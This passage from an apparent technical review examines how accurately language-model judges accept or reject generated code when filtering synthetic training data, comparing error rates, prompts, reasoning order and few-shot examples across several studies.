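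These models are also obsolete, and the paper doesn't report how often each one accepted correct programs and how often it accepted wrong ones, so the two error rates can't be calculated from its results.

### Outputs with no verdict

Models sometimes answer without giving a verdict. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B did this for 22% of the Python functions and 10% of the Java ones, while GPT-4-turbo did it only seven times in 2,686 attempts. A model that follows the answer format can still be a poor judge. The smallest DeepSeek Coder nearly always gave a verdict in Java, but its verdicts were close to worthless.

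Giving a model more answer options can make unusable answers more common. On CodeJudge-Eval, Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer for 8% of the programs when it had three options and for 48% when it had nine. Typical failures included refusing, writing a new program instead of judging the one it was given, and ignoring the required format.

Crupi and colleagues left these cases out of their error rates, and two of them checked every extracted verdict by hand, but a filter that processes millions of pairs has to rely on a parsing script. The filter keeps only pairs with a Yes, so a missing verdict has the same effect as a No. Verdicts that go missing at random lower the yield without changing the purity, but if they go missing more often for long programs, the dataset will also tilt towards short ones. A builder can check for this by comparing the pairs that received a verdict with those that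 didn't.

### Newer models on short programs

In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) ran a similar test with newer models. Five small models wrote 5,641 distinct Java solutions to 145 problems, some from CoderEval and the rest from Java versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short exercises. About 30% of the solutions were correct. The judges gave direct verdicts, answering only 0 or 1.

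GPT-4.1-mini had a false-accept rate of 23% and a false-reject rate of 16%, which gives an acceptance ratio of 3.7. This is far better than GPT-4-turbo's 1.4, but the newer model may be only part of the reason, because many of the problems were simpler and the set contained no human-written solutions. Filtering these solutions would still produce a dataset that was only 61% correct, because so few were correct to begin with.

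A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, accepted 36% of the wrong solutions and rejected 22% of the correct ones, for a ratio of 2.2. The researchers then trained several small models, without teaching them to reason, on 19,484 solutions labelled by tests. Training cut the false-accept rate of Llama 3.2 3B from 48% to 8% and that of Gemma-3 4B from 78% to 15%, but all the trained models rejected more correct code than before. After training, Qwen2.5 Coder 3B reached a kappa of 0.57, slightly above GPT-4.1-mini's 0.54. Training a small judge could therefore be a cheap option for a builder who has tests for some problems. But the same five models wrote the training and test solutions, for problems from the same benchmarks, so a judge trained this way might do worse elsewhere.

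*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.3-codex, on specifications, which are precise logical statements of what a program must do, written here for the verification tool Verus. The model judged 527 specifications that it had written itself. It accepted 49 of the 191 that failed a test-based check (26%) and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed (8%), so it was 3.6 times as likely to accept a specification that passed as one that failed. Its prompt included a few test cases, which would help a judge but are often unavailable to a filter.

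Error rates also depend on where the wrong code comes from. Crupi and colleagues (2025) planted a bug in each of 332 functions that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted. Both models rejected at least 88% of the altered functions, although GPT-4-turbo had accepted half of the wrong Java functions in the main experiment. Planted bugs may be easier to spot, in which case benchmarks that use them, like the one by Jin and Chen, will overstate how well judges catch wrong code. Inconsistent judgments may also explain part of the difference, since GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones when the researchers rewrote the same functions without changing what they do.

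### Patches to real repositories

Judges have much more trouble with changes to large codebases. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) covers patches from 35 AI coding agents for 250 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues where a project's own tests determine whether a patch resolves the issue. The judge saw the repository's name, the issue and the patch, but not the surrounding code.

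| Judge | False-accept rate, median agent | Range across agents | False-reject rate, median agent | Approximate acceptance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% | 1.9 |

Li kept the providers' default settings, so these models may have reasoned before answering, and the results don't reliably show how they judge code without reasoning. The results still show that even a recent model can accept a large share of wrong code when the task is hard and it has little context. A judge should do better on self-contained exercises.

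Within the wide ranges in the table, judges accepted a larger share of wrong patches from stronger agents, even when Li compared failed patches for the same issue. The stronger half of the agents had false-accept rates 21 to 26 points higher than the weaker half. Eight configurations of a different agent system showed the same association. A builder who switches to a better code generator should therefore measure the judge's error rates again, because the new generator will make fewer mistakes but the judge may miss a larger share of them. When Li used a judge's error rates on one agent version to correct the judge's scores for the next, the average error in comparing the two versions grew from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

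The false-accept rate also rose with difficulty. In a linear fit, it was 38 to 48 points higher for issues that no other agent had solved than for issues that every other agent had solved. Adjusting for the agent and the repository roughly halved the difference. This supports the earlier assumption that judges miss more errors on hard problems, at least for repository code. On CodeJudge-Eval, however, Zhao and colleagues found that easier problems were not consistently easier to judge.

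*PATCHEVAL* (2025) compared GPT-4.1's and Gemini 2.5's verdicts on fixes for security vulnerabilities with the results of executed tests. The verdicts matched the test results 76% to 81% of the time, but these figures don't separate false accepts from false rejects.

### When the tests are wrong

All these rates treat the test result as the truth. If the tests are too weak, a wrong program can pass, and a judge that correctly rejects it is scored as making a false reject. Suppose a function should look up a user and return null if the user doesn't exist, but the only test looks up a missing user. A function that always returns null would pass, so the study would count a judge's correct No as an error.

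In their checks of CoderEval, described earlier, Crupi and colleagues found such weak tests mostly in Java. A function that did nothing or returned a fixed value passed the tests for 26 of the 210 Java problems whose reference solution worked, but for only one of the 191 such Python problems. The 2026 study repeated the checks and removed six problems whose tests gave different results when rerun on the same code.

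These checks catch only the weakest test suites. A suite that rejects an empty function may still accept one that fails on unusual inputs. Crupi and colleagues read a sample of apparent false rejects in the 2025 study and found a few in which the judge was right and the tests had missed the bug. Zhao and colleagues instead kept only problems with many tests. The minimum ranged from 21 to 81 tests depending on difficulty, and only 457 of the original 5,000 problems met it.

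Even a modest fault in the tests can distort a judge's measured error rate. Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions are wrong, and the tests pass 10% of those along with all 300 correct ones. A judge that never makes a mistake would reject 70 of the 370 passing solutions, giving an apparent false-reject rate of 19%.

Tests can also be too strict, which creates apparent false accepts. The effect is greatest when the generator is good. Suppose 900 of 1,000 solutions are correct and the tests wrongly fail 5% of those, along with all 100 incorrect solutions. A perfect judge would accept 45 of the 145 failed solutions, so its false-accept rate would appear to be 31%.

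Model-written tests are often far stricter than that. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models wrote test suites for short Python exercises without reasoning first. The suites rejected 58% to 92% of the correct solutions, often because they enforced requirements that the problem never stated. The researchers then discarded every suite that rejected a known correct solution, the same check Crupi and colleagues made on CoderEval. This cut wrongful rejections to 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the suites survived. Even an excellent judge would appear to accept many incorrect solutions if the labels came from unchecked model-written tests.

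Strict tests could also explain why judges seem to accept more wrong patches from stronger agents. To check this, Li gave another model, GPT-5.5, the maintainers' fix and the tests, but not the test results or the judges' verdicts. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the test result for 41 of 175 failed patches that most judges had accepted (23%), and for 86 of 175 passing patches that most had rejected (49%). Where the judges and the tests agreed, it disagreed with about 3% of the results.

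Correcting for these disputes lowered the judges' average false-accept rates by only two to four points, and the link with agent strength remained. Faulty labels therefore seem to explain a small part of the false accepts, but perhaps a large part of the false rejects. But GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no engineer has independently reviewed the patches yet.

Human labels avoid some of these faults, but human raters can disagree. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared a judge with the consensus of human raters on 115 patches. The judge followed a written list of criteria for each patch. It accepted 22 of the 71 invalid patches (31%) and rejected 3 of the 44 valid ones (7%). The raters had disagreed about 14 of the 22 wrongly accepted patches before discussing them.

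## What changes when the judge explains or reasons

Most of the error rates so far come from a single prompt for each judge. Measuring the prompt's effect requires giving the same model the same programs and changing only the instructions. In some of the available experiments, the judge has to explain a verdict it has already given, and in others it has to reason before it decides.

### Explaining a verdict after giving it

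Jin and Chen ran an experiment of the first kind and reported both error rates for every prompt. They took over 700 Python tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a set of 40 small algorithms with known bugs) and paired each task with one correct and one buggy program. Five models judged all the programs under the three prompts described earlier. The first prompt asked for only a verdict, the second for a verdict with a brief explanation, and the third for a verdict followed, if it was No, by an explanation and a repaired program.

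Each cell below gives the false-accept rate, then the false-reject rate, in percent. The table omits QuixBugs, where a single program changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points.

| Judge | Benchmark | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation | Verdict, explanation, fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 2.4 / 26.2 | 0.0 / 58.5 | 0.0 / 73.2 |
| GPT-4o | MBPP | 3.7 / 35.9 | 0.0 / 74.1 | 0.0 / 87.9 |
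| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 8.5 / 25.6 | 7.3 / 23.2 | 5.5 / 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MBPP | 10.3 / 34.7 | 11.1 / 35.1 | 7.7 / 39.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | HumanEval | 2.4 / 26.2 | 1.2 / 34.1 | 0.6 / 36.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | MBPP | 6.6 / 58.5 | 6.9 / 55.7 | 5.4 / 62.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | HumanEval | 6.7 / 35.9 | 14.6 / 31.1 | 4.9 / 48.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | MBPP | 5.3 / 60.9 | 7.1 / 47.8 | 4.3 / 74.3 |
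| Llama 3.1 8B | HumanEval | 17.1 / 57.3 | 6.7 / 86.6 | 6.1 / 84.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MBPP | 3.6 / 74.7 | 0.4 / 91.9 | 1.9 / 88.2 |

GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, asking it for an explanation cut its false-accept rate from 3.7% to zero but raised its false-reject rate from 35.9% to 74.1%. If it filtered 1,000 solutions at these rates, 900 of them correct, it would keep 577 correct solutions and about 4 wrong ones when giving only a verdict. When it also gave an explanation, it would keep no wrong solutions but only 233 correct ones, 344 fewer.

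Asking for an explanation had no consistent effect on the other models. Llama 3.1 8B became much stricter, Mistral Small became more lenient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. The third prompt made all five models stricter, with fewer false accepts and more false rejects in every row.

Some of these differences may be noise. When Jin and Chen reused the third prompt to test a way of correcting rejections by running the code, they got different results. Claude's false-reject rate on HumanEval was 46.0% instead of 36.0%, and Gemini's was 25.0% instead of 34.1%, the same as with the bare verdict. A ten-point shift between prompts is weak evidence that the prompt made a difference. GPT-4o's rates barely changed between the two runs (from 73.2% to 70.7% on HumanEval and from 87.9% to 88.7% on MBPP), so its increase is real, and so is Llama's.

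The rates probably don't apply to a synthetic dataset, because the correct programs are the benchmarks' human-written reference solutions and many of the wrong ones contain planted bugs. The differences between prompts are more informative, because all the prompts were tested on the same programs.

### Why the order matters

All three of these prompts put the verdict first, so the experiment measures the effect of asking a judge to explain its verdict afterward. It doesn't test chain of thought, although Jin and Chen present the results as a challenge to the belief that step-by-step reasoning helps.

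Jin and Chen suggest that the request changes the verdict because asking for faults and repairs leads the model to assume that the code has faults. They also acknowledge that a longer prompt may imply a higher standard, in which case the judge would be doing a slightly different task.

They had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported its verdict. In 93% of the 61 cases where GPT-4o contradicted itself as a judge, it had answered No and then written an explanation favourable to the code. Some of those verdicts might have been Yes if the explanation had come first. But 61 contradictions in nearly 2,900 responses are too few to explain a rise of 30 to 50 points in the false-reject rate. Gemini mostly contradicted itself in the opposite direction, answering Yes and then listing faults.

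*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, covered only correct code. They gave the three prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct HumanEval solutions when asked for a bare verdict, 22.0% when asked for an explanation as well, and 11.0% when asked for an explanation and a fix. The 2026 study found a change in the same direction, but GPT-4o accepted 73.8% of the correct HumanEval solutions there when asked for a bare verdict. On MBPP the two studies agree to within half a percentage point. The HumanEval gap may exist because the later study assembled complete functions from a different source. If so, the way code is presented can matter almost as much as the prompt.

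### A stricter judge or a better one

When false accepts fall and false rejects rise, the judge may just have become stricter. Suppose the judge scores each program on how correct it looks and accepts every program above some threshold. Correct programs score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of incorrect programs. Raising the threshold makes the judge stricter, so it accepts fewer programs of both kinds. If the judge instead gets better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, their scores move further apart, and it can make fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other.

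Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, measures this distance with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"). If r is the false-reject rate and a is the false-accept rate,

d′ = z(1 − r) − z(a),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A judge that can't tell correct code from wrong code has a d′ of 0. The formula assumes that the impressions in both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, which is only an approximation.

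A higher acceptance ratio does not by itself show that a prompt has improved a judge's discrimination. A judge with a d′ of 1 could accept 69% of correct code and 31% of wrong code, a ratio of 2.2. With a higher threshold, the same judge could accept 31% of correct code and 7% of wrong code, a ratio of 4.6. The filtered data would be purer, but the judge would be no better at telling correct code from wrong code.

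The table below gives d′ for Jin and Chen's experiment, calculated from their error rates. The last column uses their second run of the third prompt, for which they list Mistral Small as version 3.2 instead of 3.1. GPT-4o is missing because d′ has no finite value when the false-accept rate is zero.

| Judge | Benchmark | Verdict only | Explanation | Explanation, fix | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
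| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MBPP | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | HumanEval | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | MBPP | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Mistral Small | HumanEval | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Small | MBPP | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HumanEval | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MBPP | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

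Discrimination hardly improves in any row, and in several it gets worse. GPT-4o's results fit this pattern. When it gave only a verdict, its d′ on MBPP was about 2.1. A judge with that d′, strict enough to accept only 25.9% of the correct programs, would accept on average about one of the roughly 513 wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted none, but that difference is too small to suggest better discrimination.

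Several large changes in the acceptance ratio also depend on very few programs. Claude's ratio on HumanEval rises from 30 with a bare verdict to 105 with the third prompt because it wrongly accepted one program instead of four. In the second run it wrongly accepted three, and the ratio was 28. Llama's ratio on QuixBugs drops to 0.75 with the third prompt, which would make it worse than no filter, because it accepted 12 of the 40 wrong programs and only 9 of the 40 correct ones. In the second run it accepted 7 wrong and 12 correct programs, for a ratio of 1.7. Mistral Small's ratio on HumanEval falls from 9.6 to 4.7 when it is asked to explain. This change depends on somewhat more programs, since it accepted 24 wrong ones instead of 11, but its ratio on MBPP stayed at about 7.

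A dataset builder who can easily generate new pairs may still want a stricter judge, since purity depends on the acceptance ratio and not on d′. But asking for explanations makes the judge write extra text for every pair, and the effect is unpredictable, as one of the five models became more lenient. Telling the judge to answer No when in doubt might have much the same effect without the extra text, but Jin and Chen didn't test that.

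### Reasoning first on CoderEval

Crupi and colleagues (2025) compared both orders on the same Java and Python functions, using four prompts. The first asked only for a rating of 0 or 1, the second asked for a rating and a rationale, and the third was a chain-of-thought prompt. The fourth, from an earlier project called CodeJudge, had the judge analyse the code and then decide. The table gives Cohen's kappa for three of the eight judges.

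| Judge | Language | Rating only | Rating and rationale | Chain of thought | CodeJudge prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Java | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Python | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Java | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Python | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| CodeLlama 34B | Java | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| CodeLlama 34B | Python | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

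Chain of thought raised kappa for both GPT models in both languages, by 0.05 to 0.09, while a rationale added at most 0.03. But chain of thought lowered CodeLlama 34B's kappa on Java from 0.21 to 0.10. With about 1,400 Java functions, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so GPT-4-turbo's gain of 0.05 could be due to chance, but CodeLlama's loss probably isn't. A weaker model may make more mistakes in its reasoning and then rely on them.

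These gains start from a very low level. The paper gives both error rates only for the chain-of-thought prompt and leaves the other prompts' results to its replication package, so readers can't tell from kappa alone whether reasoning reduced false accepts, false rejects or both. The small effect of the rationale doesn't contradict Jin and Chen, because a judge can become much stricter without much change in its kappa.

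### CodeJudge: analysis, then a verdict

The best evidence for having the model reason before judging comes from *CODEJUDGE* (Tong and Zhang, 2024), the source of Crupi and colleagues' fourth prompt. *CODEJUDGE* splits the judgment into two calls. In the first, the model identifies what the task requires, works through the program's logic and checks whether it covers each requirement. In the second, the model reads this analysis and answers Yes if, according to the analysis, the code is correct. Tong and Zhang compared this method with a prompt that allowed only Yes or No.

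The test programs were model-written solutions to HumanEval tasks in five languages, so their errors were natural. The table shows averages over the five languages for judges that had no reference solution. The correlation is between the judge's verdict and the test result, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, analysis first | Correlation, direct | Correlation, analysis first |
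|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.2% | 73.1% | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 62.9% | 71.5% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 69.3% | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.4% | 81.7% | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Accuracy rose in all 20 combinations of model and language. The correlation rose in 18 of them, which suggests that these judges became better at telling correct code from wrong code. But the gains in accuracy overstate the improvement. For Llama 3 8B judging Go programs, accuracy rose from 60% to 66% while the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.30. This can happen if the judge's threshold moves closer to the share of correct programs in the test set while its ability to tell correct code from wrong code stays the same or gets worse.

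On 100 harder, competition-level tasks from the APPS benchmark, Tong and Zhang found that the benefit depended on the model. Analysis raised GPT-3.5-turbo's correlation from −0.06 to 0.15 and Llama 3 70B's from 0.28 to 0.36. The smaller Llama 3 8B's correlation fell from 0.17 to 0.07, and CodeLlama 34B's stayed close to zero with either prompt. Those two models may not have been able to follow such programs well enough for a written analysis to help.

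This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the order of reasoning and verdict, because the analysis prompt also gives the judge a procedure and a narrower question (whether the code covers the required functions). Tong and Zhang's tests suggest that the procedure matters. In one comparison, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy was 65.2% with a direct prompt, 68.6% with a general instruction to think step by step, and 74.4% with CodeJudge. Adding the step-by-step instruction to CodeJudge's procedure lowered accuracy to 72.2%.

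The results for CodeLlama 34B also conflict. It gained almost nine points of accuracy in Tong and Zhang's tests, but in Crupi and colleagues' Java tests, the CodeJudge prompt cut its kappa from 0.21 to 0.06. CoderEval's functions come from real projects and are probably harder to follow than HumanEval's exercises, and some of them were written by people. The first result is more relevant to building a dataset of short exercises.

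### How reasoning goes wrong before the verdict

Tong and Zhang published two cases that show how chain of thought can fail. In the first, the task was to find the largest integer in a list that appears at least as many times as its own value. The program was correct. It counted how often each number occurs and compared each count with the number. In its reasoning, the judge first wrote that the code did not cover all the required functions and then, to support this, claimed that the code ignored how often each integer occurs.

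The prompt asked for reasoning first, but the model stated its conclusion in the first sentence and used the rest to justify it. The judge in Genetic-Instruct may be especially prone to this because it has fewer than 30 words for its reasoning, and it could easily use them on a conclusion and one supporting claim without tracing what the code does.

The second case could lead to a false accept. The function contained only a placeholder. The judge identified the placeholder and wrote its own complete solution, but its response ended with the statement that "this code snippet" covered the requirements. Anyone who extracted the verdict from that sentence would accept an empty function. This can't happen with Jin and Chen's third prompt, because the repair comes after the verdict, but it is a risk for any judge that reasons before giving its verdict. CodeJudge's analysis prompt includes an instruction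 not to provide a corrected version, and a filter prompt should probably do the same.

### When more correct code passes

In their 2025 study, Jin and Chen also tried having models reason before judging, so that they would reject fewer correct programs. One prompt has the judge list the obligations in the requirement, check the code against each and then decide. The other has it summarise what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two. The first prompt raised GPT-4o's acceptance of correct HumanEval solutions from 52.4% to 72.0%, and the second raised it to 85.4%. Across three models and three benchmarks, the new prompts raised acceptance in 14 of 18 comparisons.

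The study included no wrong code, so these prompts might only have made the judges more lenient. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Code Comprehension then Auditing for Unsupervised LLM Evaluation*, help to settle this, because the current version of their paper tests both prompts on correct and buggy programs. It reports accuracy and F1, which is the harmonic mean of purity and the share of correct code that the judge accepts. Half of the programs are correct, so the two figures determine both error rates. With accuracy A and F1 score F,

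1 − r = F(1 − A) / (1 − F)

a = (1 − r) + 1 − 2A.

GPT-4o-mini accepted 18% of correct Java programs when a simple prompt asked for a verdict with reasoning, and 23% with the comparison prompt. Its false-accept rate also rose, from 3% to 5%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the comparison prompt raised acceptance of correct Java programs from 21% to 52% and the false-accept rate from 11% to 35%. For both models, d′, which measures how well a judge distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones, barely changed. The comparison prompt therefore seems only to make a judge more lenient, so the gains in the 2025 study are probably not evidence of better judgment.

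These rates may not carry over to a filter, because half of the programs in this test had deliberately misleading comments, which made the task harder. In one example, a line correctly set a product to 1, but its comment gave the value as 0. The CodeJudge analysis followed the comment and reported that the product would always be zero. Long reasoning doesn't prevent this kind of error when the judge relies on a comment to determine what the code does.

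### Judging a description instead of the code

Patel and colleagues' own method, CoCoA, uses two separate calls. The first describes in plain language what the code does. The second receives the task and this description, without the code, and decides whether the description fits the task. The idea is that a judge may misread code if it looks for faults while still working out what the code does.

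In one example, a function returns the sum and product of a list, and should return 0 and 1 for an empty list. The code initializes the sum and product to those values, so it handles an empty list without a special check. CodeJudge's analysis wrongly reported a bug because the code had no such check. CoCoA's description covered what the code does with an empty list, step by step, and the second call accepted the code.

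The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini on the Python version of HumanEval, calculated with the formulas above. CoCoA has five levels of detail for its description. Level 2 forbids speculation about unusual inputs, level 4 requires a discussion of cases the code may have missed, and level 5 requires an exhaustive list of missed cases and weaknesses.

| Prompt | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Acceptance ratio | d′ |
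|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeJudge | 3% | 86% | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Jin and Chen's comparison prompt | 6% | 71% | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Describe and judge in one call | 5% | 74% | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| CoCoA, level 2 | 33% | 24% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| CoCoA, level 4 | 24% | 39% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| CoCoA, level 5 | 8% | 70% | 3.7 | 0.9 |

CoCoA mainly lowers the threshold for accepting code. At level 2 it accepts far more correct code than the other prompts, but it also accepts a third of the wrong code. If 70% of the solutions in a dataset were correct, filtering with CoCoA at level 2 would keep 63% of all solutions, and 84% of those kept would be correct. Jin and Chen's comparison prompt would keep only 22% of all solutions, of which 92% would be correct. CoCoA would suit a dataset builder who needs to keep as much correct code as possible, but not one who mainly wants to keep bugs out.

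F1 favours lenient judges. When half the programs in a test set are correct, a judge that answers Yes to everything scores 66.7. Patel and colleagues present CoCoA as more accurate and better balanced, largely because its F1 scores are much higher, but its best setting beat 66.7 in only 9 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. On competition-style problems from the VibePass benchmark, CoCoA's best F1 for GPT-4o-mini was 65.5, which corresponds to accepting 96% of the correct programs and 98% of the wrong ones.

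Patel and colleagues acknowledge the extra false accepts and trace most of them to descriptions that leave out small bugs, such as a "less than" sign in place of "less than or equal to". The second call can't detect a bug that the description omits, and it is instructed to assume the description is faithful. The first call is also given the task, so it may describe what the code was supposed to do. The sample description at the lowest level of detail says that the function "aims to return" the right values and repeats the requirement for empty lists.

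Accuracy depends more on which model writes the description than on which one gives the verdict, though. Patel and colleagues swapped the models in the two roles and measured average accuracy over three languages. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the description, accuracy was between 62% and 68%, whichever of three models gave the Yes-or-No verdict. When Llama 3.1 8B or a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote it, accuracy was between 56% and 59%, even with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A builder who splits the work between two models would therefore do better to use the stronger one to describe the code, and can probably save money on the judge.

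### What the judge is told to look for

The prompts for the last two rows of the table are very similar. Both ask for a detailed account of the code with worked examples, and both mention missing edge cases. Level 5 differs mainly in asking the model to list every missed case, failure and weakness. That change cut the false-accept rate from 24% to 8% and raised the false-reject rate from 39% to 70%, while d′ fell slightly. In the sample description at level 5, the model objects that the function doesn't check whether its inputs are integers, which the task never asked for. The second call then receives a list of supposed weaknesses and rejects more code.

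The judge's threshold can therefore move whether the reasoning comes after the verdict or before it. In Jin and Chen's experiments, it moved when the judge also had to justify its verdict and repair the code. Here, it moves when the judge looks for faults while reasoning. The effect of reasoning length is also hard to isolate, because longer analyses tend to include more speculation about what might go wrong. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), which has models pick the better of two responses, says that models trained to reason perform better because they analyze the code at greater length, but those models also differ from the others in their training.

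A cleaner test would keep the question and the criteria fixed and vary only how much the model can reason before it answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) makes such a comparison for answers to general questions. In one condition, the model is given a question and an answer and must immediately reply Yes or No. In the other, it first writes up to 256 tokens of step-by-step reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), then gives its Yes or No in response to a second prompt. Researchers could apply the same design to code, using test results as the reference labels and reporting both error rates. They could also use it to check whether a limit as tight as the 30 words in Genetic-Instruct is too short for reasoning to help the judge.

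## Few-shot examples, stated criteria and repeated verdicts

Besides asking for reasoning, a prompt can show the judge few-shot examples. In the Genetic-Instruct prompt, each example gives a short reason before the verdict.

Examples can show the exact output format, so that a script can find the verdict. They can also show how strict to be, which a word like "correct" leaves open. An example where the verdict is No because a sorting function crashes on an empty list shows the judge that unusual inputs count. The judge will probably imitate any reasoning in the examples, so an example that traces an input through the code should be more useful than one with reasoning that only asserts the code is correct.

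The choice of examples matters too. *In-Context Learning as an Effective Estimator of Functional Correctness of LLM-Generated Code* (Das, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) includes an example labelled "No" that is meant to replace each space in a string with "%20". The code looks fine, but it crashes because the Python function it uses needs two strings of equal length. If all the "No" examples had obvious faults, the judge might learn to reject only code with obvious faults and accept more code with subtle ones.

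An unequal number of Yes and No examples could also bias the judge. A language model predicts how a text continues, so a prompt where most examples end in Yes may make another Yes more likely. The order of the examples could matter too, because the last one is closest to the judge's verdict.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose a judge has a d′ of 1.5, uses the share of Yes examples as the base rate, and sets its threshold to minimize errors. With equal numbers of Yes and No examples, both error rates would be 23%. With three Yes examples for every No, the false-accept rate would be 49% and the false-reject rate 7%. The acceptance ratio would fall from 3.4 to 1.9, although the judge would be just as good at telling correct from wrong code. Real judges may react less strongly to the mix of examples.

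Training may have a similar effect. The small judges that Crupi and colleagues trained in 2026 became stricter after training on solutions of which about 70% were wrong. That mix can't fully explain the change, because the judges' kappa also rose. But a judge trained on mostly wrong code could be too strict for a dataset that is mostly correct.

### What experiments with examples found

Examples have helped with related tasks. *CodeQueries* (2022) had a model mark the parts of a program that answer a question, such as whether a web app runs in debug mode. Adding examples improved the results, especially on negative cases. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024), a review of research on code security, cites a study in which adding examples to prompts consistently improved vulnerability detection.

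The evidence on judging correctness is more mixed. Crupi and colleagues gave each judge two examples, one correct and one wrong, usually for the same programming task. They picked the training solution most similar to the code being judged and paired it with one that had the opposite label. The examples barely changed Cohen's kappa, even though such pairs should be a good way to show what separates correct code from wrong code.

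| Judge | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 0.5B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The paper gives the error rates for the two-example prompt only in its replication package, so the examples may still have made the judges stricter or more lenient.

Zhao and colleagues found much larger effects on the easy version of CodeJudge-Eval, where the judge chooses among three options. A single example raised macro F1 by 14.4 points for GPT-4o, 4.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16.9 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Adding more examples lowered the scores again, which they think may be because longer prompts interfere with reasoning.

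The difference between the two studies may come from the answer format. Without examples, GPT-3.5-turbo had a macro F1 of 18.7 on this task, below the 25.7 for random guessing, so the example may mainly have taught it how to use the answer options. Crupi and colleagues asked only for a 0 or a 1, so an example had less to teach. A judge filter uses the same simple format, so their result probably applies better to filtering.

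Zhao and colleagues also tried an example with worked reasoning. Compared with a plain example, it helped on the versions with six and nine options but sometimes hurt on the version with three. They suggest that deciding whether code is correct doesn't require the detailed analysis shown in the example.

Das and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and wrong examples, usually four of each, chosen for their similarity to the case being judged. They ranked solutions by the probability that their judge, CodeLlama 7B, gave to "yes", and scored how well this put correct solutions above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. In their main version, examples improved the ranking in six of eight comparisons and worsened it in two. The largest gain was from 0.80 to 0.88, on Python programs that CodeLlama 7B had written, and no other change exceeded 0.023. Because a ranking doesn't depend on the judge's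 threshold, the gains suggest slightly better discrimination but don't show how examples would change the two error rates.

None of these experiments varied the balance of Yes and No examples and reported both error rates. An experiment could follow the design of Jin and Chen, who gave the same programs to the same models under different prompts. The researchers would keep the instructions fixed and use eight examples, of which two, four or six end in Yes. They would test each mix with several sets of examples in several orders, because the effect of one unusual set could be mistaken for an effect of the mix. They would also need to test a prompt that describes the output format precisely but gives no examples, to measure how much of any gain comes from the format alone.

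With 1,000 naturally wrong programs and a false-accept rate of 20%, the standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points, so a five-point shift would be clear. If the error rates moved in opposite directions while d′ stayed the same, the examples would have changed only the judge's strictness. The same design could compare examples with obvious bugs to examples with subtle ones.

### The WaveCoder discriminator

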